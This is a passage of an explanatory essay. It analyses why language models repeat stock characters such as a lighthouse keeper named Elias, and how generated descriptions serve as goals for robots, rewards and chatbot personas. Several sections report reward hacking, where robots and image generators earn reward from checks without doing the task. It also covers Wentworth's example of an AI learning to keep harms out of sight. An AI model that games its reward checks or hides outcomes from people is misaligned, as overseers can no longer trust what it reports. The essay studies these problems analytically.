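Hamilton and Mimno first checked 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in the novels. Amateur fiction doesn't explain the pattern either. Of 272,600 stories posted on Reddit, 50 contained the name Elias and 235 contained a lighthouse.

Next they examined the web text OLMo 3 was trained on, about 3.9 billion documents. They trained a program to recognize fiction, since a name could be rare on the web overall but common in stories. Even in the fiction, "Elias" occurred only 4 times per million words and "lighthouse" 4.6 times.

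That left the data from the later stages of training, where the same program found 78,958 stories, 3,053 of them containing any of the 11 words. Those stories made up 3.0 percent of the stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. The rise suggests that the later of these stages matter more, but for preference data Hamilton and Mimno looked only at the preferred answers. If the rejected answers mention lighthouses just as often, preference training would not make the model more likely to write about them.

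The table shows how often four of the words occur per million words.

| Word | Claude | Gemini | GPT | OLMo | Novels | OLMo's later training stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 10.1 |

Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, but only OLMo's training data was searchable. The fairest comparison is therefore between OLMo's stories and its later training data. "Elias" is 17 times as frequent in the stories as in that data, "Elara" 61 times and "lighthouse" 194 times.

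Simple copying does not easily explain this. If OLMo returned its later training stories in proportion to how often they occur, about 96 stories in 100 would contain none of the 11 words. Across the four models, only about 12 stories in 100 contain none of them.

It doesn't rule out sharpened frequency, though. Suppose lighthouse stories make up 1 percent of a model's stored stories, and 990 other kinds make up 0.1 percent each. Cubing these weights raises the share of lighthouse stories to 50 percent. Sharpening can therefore make a rare kind of story dominate the output, as long as every other kind is rarer.

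It is unclear whether that holds for OLMo. The most prominent topics in its later training stories include fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, so some famous characters may well occur more often than Elias. But people usually name the characters when they ask for fan fiction, and lighthouse stories could still be the most common kind among the training examples that answer a bare "write a story". Hamilton and Mimno's counts don't separate the stories by the request that produced them, though somebody could do this fairly easily because the data is public.

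### Avoiding famous characters

Hamilton and Mimno noticed that several topics in the later training data contain crude humor and adult material, which OLMo 3 rarely writes. They speculate that tuning teaches models to avoid such material and copyrighted characters. Harmless stories about lighthouse keepers would then be overrepresented in what the models still write.

Avoidance can't be the whole explanation. To raise the share of stories with one of the 11 words from 3.9 to 88 percent by removal alone, tuning would have to suppress more than 99 percent of the other stories, and many of those are presumably harmless too. The conjecture also requires some of the narrowing that biased raters or fine-tuning can cause.

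It also doesn't explain why models write about lighthouses in particular. Mayors are just as inoffensive, and the word "mayor" appears almost three times as often as "lighthouse" in OLMo's later training stories. Yet OLMo writes "lighthouse" about seven times as often as "mayor".

An anonymous website, *Elias & Clara*, offers weak evidence that models avoid famous names. When its author asked models to name the lead in a literary love story, the most common answers were Romeo and Elizabeth. When asked to write a love story, the models called a character Elias about 30 percent of the time. The author concludes that models invent Elias when they have to avoid the famous names. But human novelists wouldn't call a new hero Romeo either, even without being trained to avoid the name.

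The conjecture is untested, but OLMo 3 would be a suitable model for an experiment. Researchers could first request stories from the version saved after each training stage, to see when the lighthouses appear. They could then repeat the later training on several copies of the same base model, each with a different change to the data:

- One copy would train without the examples that discourage famous characters and adult material. If the conjecture is right, it should write fewer lighthouse stories and more about known characters.
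- Another would keep those examples but lose the 3,053 stories. Under the conjecture, some other harmless stock story should take over. If the lighthouses stayed, their source would have to be elsewhere.
- In a third, every lighthouse in the training stories would become a windmill. If windmills then filled half of the model's stories, those few examples would clearly be responsible.

The second and third changes matter because finding the words in a dataset doesn't show that the dataset caused the pattern. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno as having traced the pattern to its source documents, which overstates the evidence.

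### Learning from other models

*Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026) quotes an email in which Hamilton suggests another cause. Developers produce much of their training data with other models, including other companies' models, so most models are related. Hamilton traces them back to GPT-3.5 through WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT that developers have used to make further training sets. The name Elias occurs in 166 of the conversations. On this account, models trained on WildChat picked up the lighthouse style, and developers spread it when they used those models to write new data.

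Repeated training of this kind could turn a slight preference into a strong one. In the example above, lighthouse stories began at 1 percent. Suppose each new model learns only from its predecessor's stories and raises their probabilities to the power 1.5. The share of lighthouse stories grows to 3 percent in the first generation, 15 percent in the second and 71 percent in the third. In practice, developers mix in a lot of other text, which should slow this growth.

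The name Elara is the best evidence for this explanation. It is almost absent from the novels, so human novelists are an unlikely source, but it occurs 108 times per million words in OLMo's later training stories. About three-quarters of those stories come from WildChat or datasets derived from it.

The differences between the models are harder to explain. Claude writes "lighthouse" more often than the other three but hardly ever writes "Elias". If all four models had inherited the same character, his name would probably appear along with the lighthouse. The models seem to share a setting and a type of job, but each most often uses a different name.

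The narrowing can also start without inheritance. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024), an earlier paper by Hamilton, studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found more mode collapse in each successive version of GPT-3. The two explanations are compatible, because one model could come to repeat a kind of story during tuning and others could then learn it from that model's output. Training another copy of OLMo on human-written stories instead of the chatbots' stories would help separate them. The lighthouses should mostly disappear if the model had inherited them. If avoidance were enough, the model should settle on some harmless kind of story that people had written.

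Elias may not stay rare. According to May, Google searches for "Elias Thorne" were flat until late 2025 and peaked in early 2026. Amazon now lists Elias Thorne as the author of a thriller, a book on Greek mythology and a handbook of alternative cancer treatments. If later models train on pages like these, Elias could go from a character that models repeatedly invent to a known individual.

### What replaces a banned name

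Models also reuse invented names for other kinds of characters. Voss, in *AI Names*, asked Claude 100 times to name a spaceship pilot for a novel. "Kira Voss" came back 31 times and "Kira Vance" 19 times. Voss had at first suspected that Claude used the surname because it knew who was asking.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured the concentration of names in 44,782 stories by 20 models, in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five given items, so the requests were narrower than "write a story". Even so, a model's favorite name went to 21 percent of its named characters on average, and its top five names to 45 percent. (These averages leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely names anyone.)

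Real-world popularity does not fully explain the models' favorite names. In English, Spanish and German, none of the models' five most common names was among the top five in records of real people's names. In French, Leo led both lists, but 16.6 percent of the models' characters had the name, compared with 0.7 percent of newborns.

The study also contains the best available test of the prediction that excluding the first choice yields the next strongest. When the researchers gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them, new favorites appeared:

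| Model | Favorite before the ban | Favorite under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Tiber (68) | Hemlock (44) |
| Ministral 3 14B | Elias (30) | Veyra (42) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | Elara (74) | Zog (30) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Elias (75) | Zorion and Thalric (19 each) |

The numbers in brackets are counts of characters in roughly 200 stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues call this a balloon effect, because suppressing one name makes another more common. The ban still cut the average share of the top name from 21 to 8 percent, and the chance that two characters had the same name from about 7 percent to under 2. A vaguer instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't help.

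An exemplar model predicts new favorites when names are banned, but the runner-up to Elias should then be another ordinary name such as Thomas, not Zorion. In English, the share of characters whose names appear in US birth records fell from 52 to 20 percent under the ban. The list of forbidden names probably acts as a cue that sends the model toward fantasy fiction, just as the request for an unusual fruit acted as a cue for durian. In an extreme case, Llama 3.3 70B started naming its characters when given a list of names to avoid, and called 78 of them Zorvath.

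Models can produce less obvious names when asked differently. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had each model write the story with placeholders and then propose five sets of names with probabilities. A program then drew one of the sets. This alone reduced the chance of a shared name by 89 percent. With this method alone, one of the Qwen models still used Elara most often throughout the run. That changed only when the program also penalized names it had already used.

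### What kind of thing is Elias?

Elias is a recurring invention, and none of the theories explains him well in its simplest form. A prototype of a story would have a common name and a common setting, but neither "Elias" nor "lighthouse" is common in the data anyone has searched. A sampler that had learned the distribution of its training stories would write about a lighthouse only occasionally. An exemplar theory requires a stored individual, and the language models don't seem to share one.

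Hamilton and Mimno suggest that models draw names, jobs and places from a common pool. When they extend their list to 61 words, 49.1 percent of the stories contain a name, a job and a place from it. Any combination counts, including Mara the baker in a village, so these stories don't necessarily share the same trio. The pattern looks more like what the students did when they recombined pairs of letters into new flu viruses than like the retrieval of a whole character.

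If Gemini has stored one character, "Elias" and "lighthouse" should occur in the same stories far more often than their separate frequencies imply. The published percentages allow only a rougher check. For all four models together, "lighthouse" and "keeper" must appear together in at least 33 percent of the stories, compared with 25 percent if they were unrelated, but this is hardly surprising because lighthouse keeper is an ordinary job title.

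An exemplar model can be extended to explain all this. Its stored items could be names and settings instead of whole stories, sharpening could make rare items common, and the wording of the request could favor a few items over the rest. Each assumption is reasonable and has some support from earlier cases. Together they could explain any character, including Mara the baker, if the theorist infers the stored items from what the generative model writes.

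To avoid this, proponents of the theory have to identify the stored items from the training data before anyone generates a story. In the most promising version, a bare request retrieves the few training stories that answered bare requests, much as an image model can copy a training picture when only a few fit the prompt. This version is testable because it predicts that lighthouses are the most common setting in those stories, and that replacing them with windmills would change what the model writes. Until someone checks, Elias is compatible with an exemplar model but isn't evidence for one.

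## Descriptions used as goals

A person who asks an image generator for a plumber and gets Mario can look at the picture and ask again. But people also use descriptions to set goals for robots, to reward software during training and to give chatbots a character, and a machine may act on the result before anyone checks it. Whether a memorized or stereotyped result is a failure depends on what the person wanted.

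### Four ways to want a plumber

A developer who asks for "a plumber for my game" might accept any plumber, or might want a typical one whom players will recognize at a glance, a particular one the developer already has in mind, or a new one whom no player has met. The table shows which results would satisfy each wish.

| The developer wants | Mario | A stock plumber with overalls and a wrench | An original design |
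|---|---|---|---|
| Any plumber | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A typical plumber | Arguably | Yes | Probably not |
| A particular plumber | Only if it is Mario | Only by luck | Only by luck |
| A new plumber | No | Barely | Yes |

Mario is the video game plumber people name first, but he is a poor example of plumbers in general, so he is typical in only one sense. The stock plumber is new if nobody has drawn exactly that man before, but he would hardly satisfy a developer who hoped for something original. Even the first row is too simple, because Nintendo owns Mario, and a developer who would accept any plumber probably means any plumber the game can legally use.

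### Donnellan's two uses of a description

The philosopher Keith Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and definite descriptions*, drew a related distinction between two uses of a description. Suppose somebody finds Smith's body, sees how brutal the killing was, and says "Smith's murderer is insane". The speaker means whoever killed Smith and doesn't need to know who that is. Donnellan calls this the attributive use. Now suppose Jones is on trial for the murder, and a spectator in court says the same sentence about him. In this referential use, the description serves to pick out Jones. The spectator could just as well have used his name, and has still picked him out even if he turns out to be innocent.

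A developer with a particular plumber in mind uses the description much as the spectator does. The other three wishes are closer to the attributive use, because the plumber has to fit the description. A practical way to tell the two uses apart is to check whether a name would serve the person as well as the description. A name would be enough for a quiz question, but not for a game designer.

Donnellan thought the difference didn't depend on any ambiguity in the sentence's grammar or meaning. If so, a model can't always tell from a prompt alone which use the person intends, and would also need to know something about the situation.

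Donnellan's distinction only partly fits category requests. He wrote about definite descriptions such as "Smith's murderer", which imply that exactly one person fits, as "a plumber" does not. His examples are also statements, which are true or false, whereas requests succeed or fail. Most importantly, the distinction doesn't separate a request for any plumber from a request for a typical or new one, which is the difference at issue in most disagreements about Mario.

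The prompt "video game plumber" leads an image model to produce Mario, even though no speaker intended the phrase to refer to him. Saying that the model treats the phrase as if it referred to Mario therefore describes the result but doesn't explain it.

### An argument about goals

The worry about using descriptions as goals has four premises:

1. A description fixes a set of acceptable results, not a single one.
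2. A generator returns a few members of this set most of the time.
3. Those members have details that nobody asked for.
4. A check against the description passes them anyway, because the extra details don't conflict with it.

If all four are true, a machine that takes the generated result as its goal may give the extra details as much weight as the requested ones, and the check will not detect this.

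People describing what they want leave out conditions that they expect a listener to supply, such as not using Nintendo's character. More outputs therefore fit the description than the person would accept. This makes the worry more serious, but it also means that part of the problem lies in the description rather than the generator. Even a generator that sampled evenly from everything that fits the description would sometimes return something unwanted.

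Concentration has exceptions, such as the models' answers for occupations, and it isn't always a problem. Most people who ask for a tree are well served by an oak. This reply is stronger than it may seem, because it can hold even when people have a particular tree in mind. Suppose that 31 percent of them are thinking of an oak and that ten other trees share the rest equally. A model that always answers "oak" satisfies 31 percent of them. A model that draws its answers in the same proportions as people's wishes satisfies only

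$$0.31^2+10\times0.069^2\approx 14\%$$

With one try, the favorite is the best guess, but this advantage disappears for people who can ask again. Someone thinking of a willow who asks the varied model ten times has a 51 percent chance of getting one. With a model that answers "oak" 95 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly, the chance is about 5 percent. The argument for giving the favorite also fails for anyone who wants something new, so it is convincing for trees, where most people probably want any tree or a typical one, but much less so for characters and stories.

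Unrequested details are unavoidable, because nobody can draw a plumber without choosing a height. They do harm only if they are wrong for the purpose and something later depends on them. Some are useful, and a robot may need them.

The claim about checks is true of the consistency check that He and colleagues used, which accepted Mario. But a developer can add a check for known characters. Checks can also pass results that don't fit the description at all. That is a fault in the check, and it doesn't show that the description left too much open. Much of the evidence about machines that learn from descriptions involves this second kind of failure.

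### Robots that act on a generated picture

*DALL-E-Bot* (Kapelyukh, Vosylius and Johns, 2022) describes an early example, in which a robot arm arranged objects on a table. The robot photographed the objects and listed them in a prompt such as "A fork, a knife, a plate, and a spoon, top-down". OpenAI's DALL-E 2 then generated a batch of pictures. A program discarded pictures that had the wrong number of objects or overlapping objects, and from the rest chose the one whose objects looked most like the real ones. The robot then moved each object to its position in that picture.

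The prompt didn't specify where anything should go, so every position was an unrequested detail, and the purpose was to supply those details. Forty people rated from 1 to 10 how happy they would be with the arrangements. The robot's arrangements averaged 8.46, compared with 3.52 for a program that lined the objects up in a row. This supports the reply about oaks, since most people evidently wanted a typical table setting.

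But a typical setting doesn't suit everyone. In another test, ten people, some of them left-handed, laid the table themselves, and the system predicted where a missing object belonged. The median error was 2.1 centimeters for the knife and about 5 for the fork. A median can hide large errors for a minority, such as left-handed diners who swap the knife and fork. Kapelyukh and colleagues suggest that the model may infer such preferences from objects already on the table, but they left this for future work.

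Later systems use pictures as goals for more complicated tasks. According to *SAGE* (2025), earlier generators often produced poor pictures of goals for tasks they hadn't been trained on. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, measured how much the choice of generator matters. They gave goal pictures from different generators to the same simulated robot and counted how often it completed tasks of one to five steps. Their own method first predicts where the objects will end up and then draws the picture.

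| Goal | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real picture of the finished task | 73.6% | – |
| Picture by their best model | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Picture by Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| Text only | 59.0% | 0.2% |

The robot's success depended mainly on whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state. Across nine generators, these two measures had rank correlations of about 0.9 with success, while photorealism had almost none. Gemini's pictures looked better, but the robot succeeded less often with them. This ranking didn't hold in a second simulator, designed to predict how real robots perform, where Gemini came first with 12.5 percent, ahead of 10.4 percent for the best of the team's models.

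Chatterjee and colleagues think that general image editors do badly on long tasks because they make unrequested changes. Each generated picture is the starting point for the next, so such changes would build up. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. Success fell even more steeply with text alone, where there were no pictures in which errors could build up, so some of the decline must have another cause, such as the robot's own mistakes. When the team removed its method's prediction of where objects should end up, success on one-step tasks fell from 73.1 to 60.1 percent. That shows the importance of getting a requested detail right, but it doesn't test the effect of unrequested changes.

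Unrequested details can also help. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a robot model from Physical Intelligence that can follow text together with generated pictures of the next few seconds. A picture shows how the arm should grasp a fridge handle, which, they point out, the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify.

The pictures also helped the robot do a task missing from its training data, which showed robots taking food from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way. When told to do the reverse, the robot succeeded only with the generated pictures. If generators always pulled a machine toward the most common case, the pictures should have made this harder. They probably didn't because the picture generator had learned from a huge range of web images and videos, so it didn't have the same bias as the robot. This was a single task, though, and the instruction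 specified the destination, which a category request would have left open.

These studies show that a generated picture can guide a robot and that errors in the picture matter. None of them tested whether robots repeatedly receive the same few goals. The claim that a robot might pursue a scene the image generator memorized, instead of what its user wanted, is an inference from how image generators behave elsewhere.

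### Rewards computed from a sentence

A description can also act as a goal through a reward. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot with sentences such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". They used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text as lists of numbers, with matching pairs close together. If *L(d)* is the list for the sentence *d* and *I(s)* is the list for a picture of the robot in state *s*, the reward is their cosine similarity:

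$$R(s)=\frac{L(d)\cdot I(s)}{\lVert L(d)\rVert\,\lVert I(s)\rVert}$$

The robot learned five of eight poses perfectly, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64 percent of attempts and never managed to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the results and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose at least half the time.

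Only the largest of four versions of CLIP could teach the robot to kneel. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, also found that larger models give more accurate rewards. The robot knelt in 36 percent of attempts with the simulation's original colors and textures, and in 91 percent with more realistic ones. Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that realistic scenes work better because they are closer to the pictures CLIP was trained on.

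The study shows that one sentence can be enough to describe a goal when any member of the category will do, as any way of kneeling would here. It doesn't report whether the robot always knelt the same way, but a tiny difference in reward could determine the pose, just as it could decide between two equally good jokes. Rocamonde and colleagues also warn that the reward will be wrong if the sentence leaves out part of what the person intends, and that this risk grows with more complex tasks.

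Later work found a more basic problem: the model judging a task can reward a robot that hasn't completed it. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to judge whether a robot had completed a task. In one experiment, the robot earned more and more reward on a nut-assembly task without ever assembling the nut. In another, the robot had to pick up a can and put it in the right place, and the model judged the task complete in 26.1 percent of the video clips in which it was unfinished.

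False passes do the most damage early in training, when real successes are rare. If a robot succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts and the check passes all of those plus 26.1 percent of the failures, the share of passes that are real is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.261}\approx 17\%$$

The robot would then get most of its reward for failing.

*VLAW* (2026) reports the same tendency in a model that answers "yes" or "no". Counting only answers where the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced false passes in a sample of 40 attempts. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in image generators trained by reward. They learned to produce images with unrealistic flaws that still scored highly, even when the reward measured how well the image matched the prompt.

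The argument about goals concerns outcomes that fit the description but are still unwanted, so these results support it less directly than they may seem to. When the robot has only lifted the can, the can isn't in the right place, and the check has accepted an outcome outside the described set. The same training pressure could plausibly affect details that a check doesn't cover, but these studies didn't measure that.

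### Characters set by description

Developers and users often describe who a chatbot should be. Under Anthropic's proposed "persona selection model", a language model learns to simulate many real and fictional characters during its initial training, and the assistant users talk to is one of them. If this is right, a prompt that describes a wise tutor is a request for a category of character, and the model could return a known individual or a stereotype.

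Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025 that harmless biographical facts can lead a model to adopt the persona of the notorious person they fit, much as descriptive words can lead an image model to draw Mario. A model can therefore adopt a character nobody named. An ordinary description such as "a wise tutor" may not have the same effect, because it could fit thousands of people.

Another way to study this is to remove the name from a character description. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, had three models play well-known characters with and without their names. On a Chinese test that scores consistency with the character from 1 to 5, GPT-4o's average fell from 2.88 to 2.79 without the name. The averages for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B hardly changed. On a second test, a language model compared pairs of answers and more often chose the one written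 with the name.

Peng and Chen conclude that names let models draw on what they remember about a character. The small size of the drop is harder to interpret because they removed only the name of the character being played. In their example, Harry Potter's profile still mentions his friends Ron and Hermione. The models may have played the part well from the description alone, or they may have retrieved the same character without the name. Replacing the friends' names as well would help separate these explanations.

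A description can also return a character with unrequested traits. In an example from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Google's Gemma 2 27B was prompted to play a judge who follows legal precedent, and it introduced itself as "Judge LawBot", an AI. The prompt didn't mention AI, but Gemma tended to produce nonhuman versions of roles. Judges are typically human, so this seems to reflect the model's training as an assistant more than the usual features of the category.

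*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) applies the persona selection model to a novel member in the strictest sense, a character with no stored example. No superintelligent AI appears in the training data, so a model trained to become one would have to extrapolate from the characters in that data, and the result might have different goals from people's. A reply to the post objects that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Neither argument is backed by experiments, and the studies of plumbers and trees offer little help in predicting how a model would extrapolate so far.

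### The pointers problem

All this assumes that the person and the machine mean the same thing by "plumber" or "tree". Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what would make that true. People care about trees, cars and other people's happiness, not about patterns of light reaching their eyes. Their values therefore depend on latent variables, which a model of the world infers but can't observe directly. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to these variables, and what "correspond" means.

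Some concepts plausibly correspond to something in the world. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien that thinks very differently could notice that studying one tree gives information about others. Other concepts may correspond to nothing. Someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy, but a machine that tried to help would find no ghosts.

Wentworth gives an example of how this can go wrong. An AI shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but most of the pictures don't show it, so the person gives low rankings only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The AI could learn that people want such killings kept out of sight. Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because people can't predict all the consequences of those actions.

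Observing what people do isn't enough to identify their values either. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) explains that many different values are consistent with the same behavior. Wentworth adds that people can care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, and then no choice could reveal how much they care.

This problem is broader than the argument about goals and separate from it. A model could have an accurate concept of a tree and still answer "oak" every time, or it could give varied answers from a category slightly different from the one the person meant. The two problems occur together when a machine uses pictures to measure success, because a picture of a smiling person doesn't show whether the person is happy.

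Wentworth's argument uses an idealized person who reasons perfectly from a model of the world. Ordinary goals may need much less than a general solution; a robot can kneel, for example, without a theory of reference. Making people happy is a harder goal because much of what matters can't be seen. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), a follow-up post, notes that readers have taken several related issues as the main one, so people who disagree about how hard the problem is may be talking about different problems.

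### Comparing the remedies

Stating exclusions works best when the person knows what to exclude. A developer can rule out Mario but can't list every minor character in every forgotten game. Excluding one common answer can also lead to another, as when a request for an unusual fruit often returned durian. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), one AI agent turns the user's instructions into a goal with constraints and conditions for completion, and a second agent carries it out. Exclusions fit naturally among the constraints, but this setup can't be relied on to supply exclusions that nobody thought of.

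Asking for a range of options, as Verbalized Sampling does, shows the person what their description left open. This suits someone with a particular plumber in mind, since recognizing him is easier than describing him. But somebody has to look through the options, which would be hard with Ai and colleagues' robot because it gets new goal pictures at least every four seconds. DALL-E-Bot automates the choice by generating several pictures and filtering them, which raised its average rating to 8.46, from 5.95 when it used the first picture. However, its filter compares the pictures with the objects on the table, not with what the user wants.

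Several examples can show what a sentence leaves out. Gumbsch and colleagues had a second model rewrite the instruction for the can task until it gave better judgements on three demonstrations. The share of unfinished clips that passed fell from 26.1 percent to zero, but the share of real successes that the check missed rose from zero to 31 percent. This trade is deliberate, because the method gives rejecting failures 100 times as much weight as recognizing successes. The figures come from the same demonstrations used to improve the instruction, so they probably overstate the improvement. It still carried over to a real robot, which learned to put a lid on a pot about as well as with a manually programmed reward.

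Examples also contain details that nobody requested. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that rewritten instructions could fit the demonstrations too closely and fail if, for example, the camera moves. One rewritten instruction described a blue stick as red, apparently because the model perceived it as red. Similarly, a developer who supplies three examples of plumbers with mustaches may get another plumber with a mustache.

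For someone who wants a new plumber, testing for novelty is the most direct remedy. A result *y* would have to fit the description and also differ enough from every known individual *k*:

$$\text{fit}(y)\ge a\quad\text{and}\quad\max_k s(y,k)\le b$$

Here *s* is similarity, and *a* and *b* are limits that somebody has to choose. Both conditions are necessary, because a test for novelty alone would accept something outside the category, such as a teapot. The list of known individuals should include what the model has already given other people, or a recurring invention such as Elias would pass every time. A company that runs a model could keep such a list, but an individual user can't.

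None of the robot or reward studies compared exclusions, spreads and novelty tests with one another, so how well each would work for machine goals is still a guess. Novelty is the wrong test for many goals, since a person who wants the table laid for dinner rarely wants an original arrangement. For complex tasks, Rocamonde and colleagues suggest a model that can discuss the goal with the user. In the plumber example, asking the user whether the character has to be new would be enough to rule out Mario for people who don't want him.
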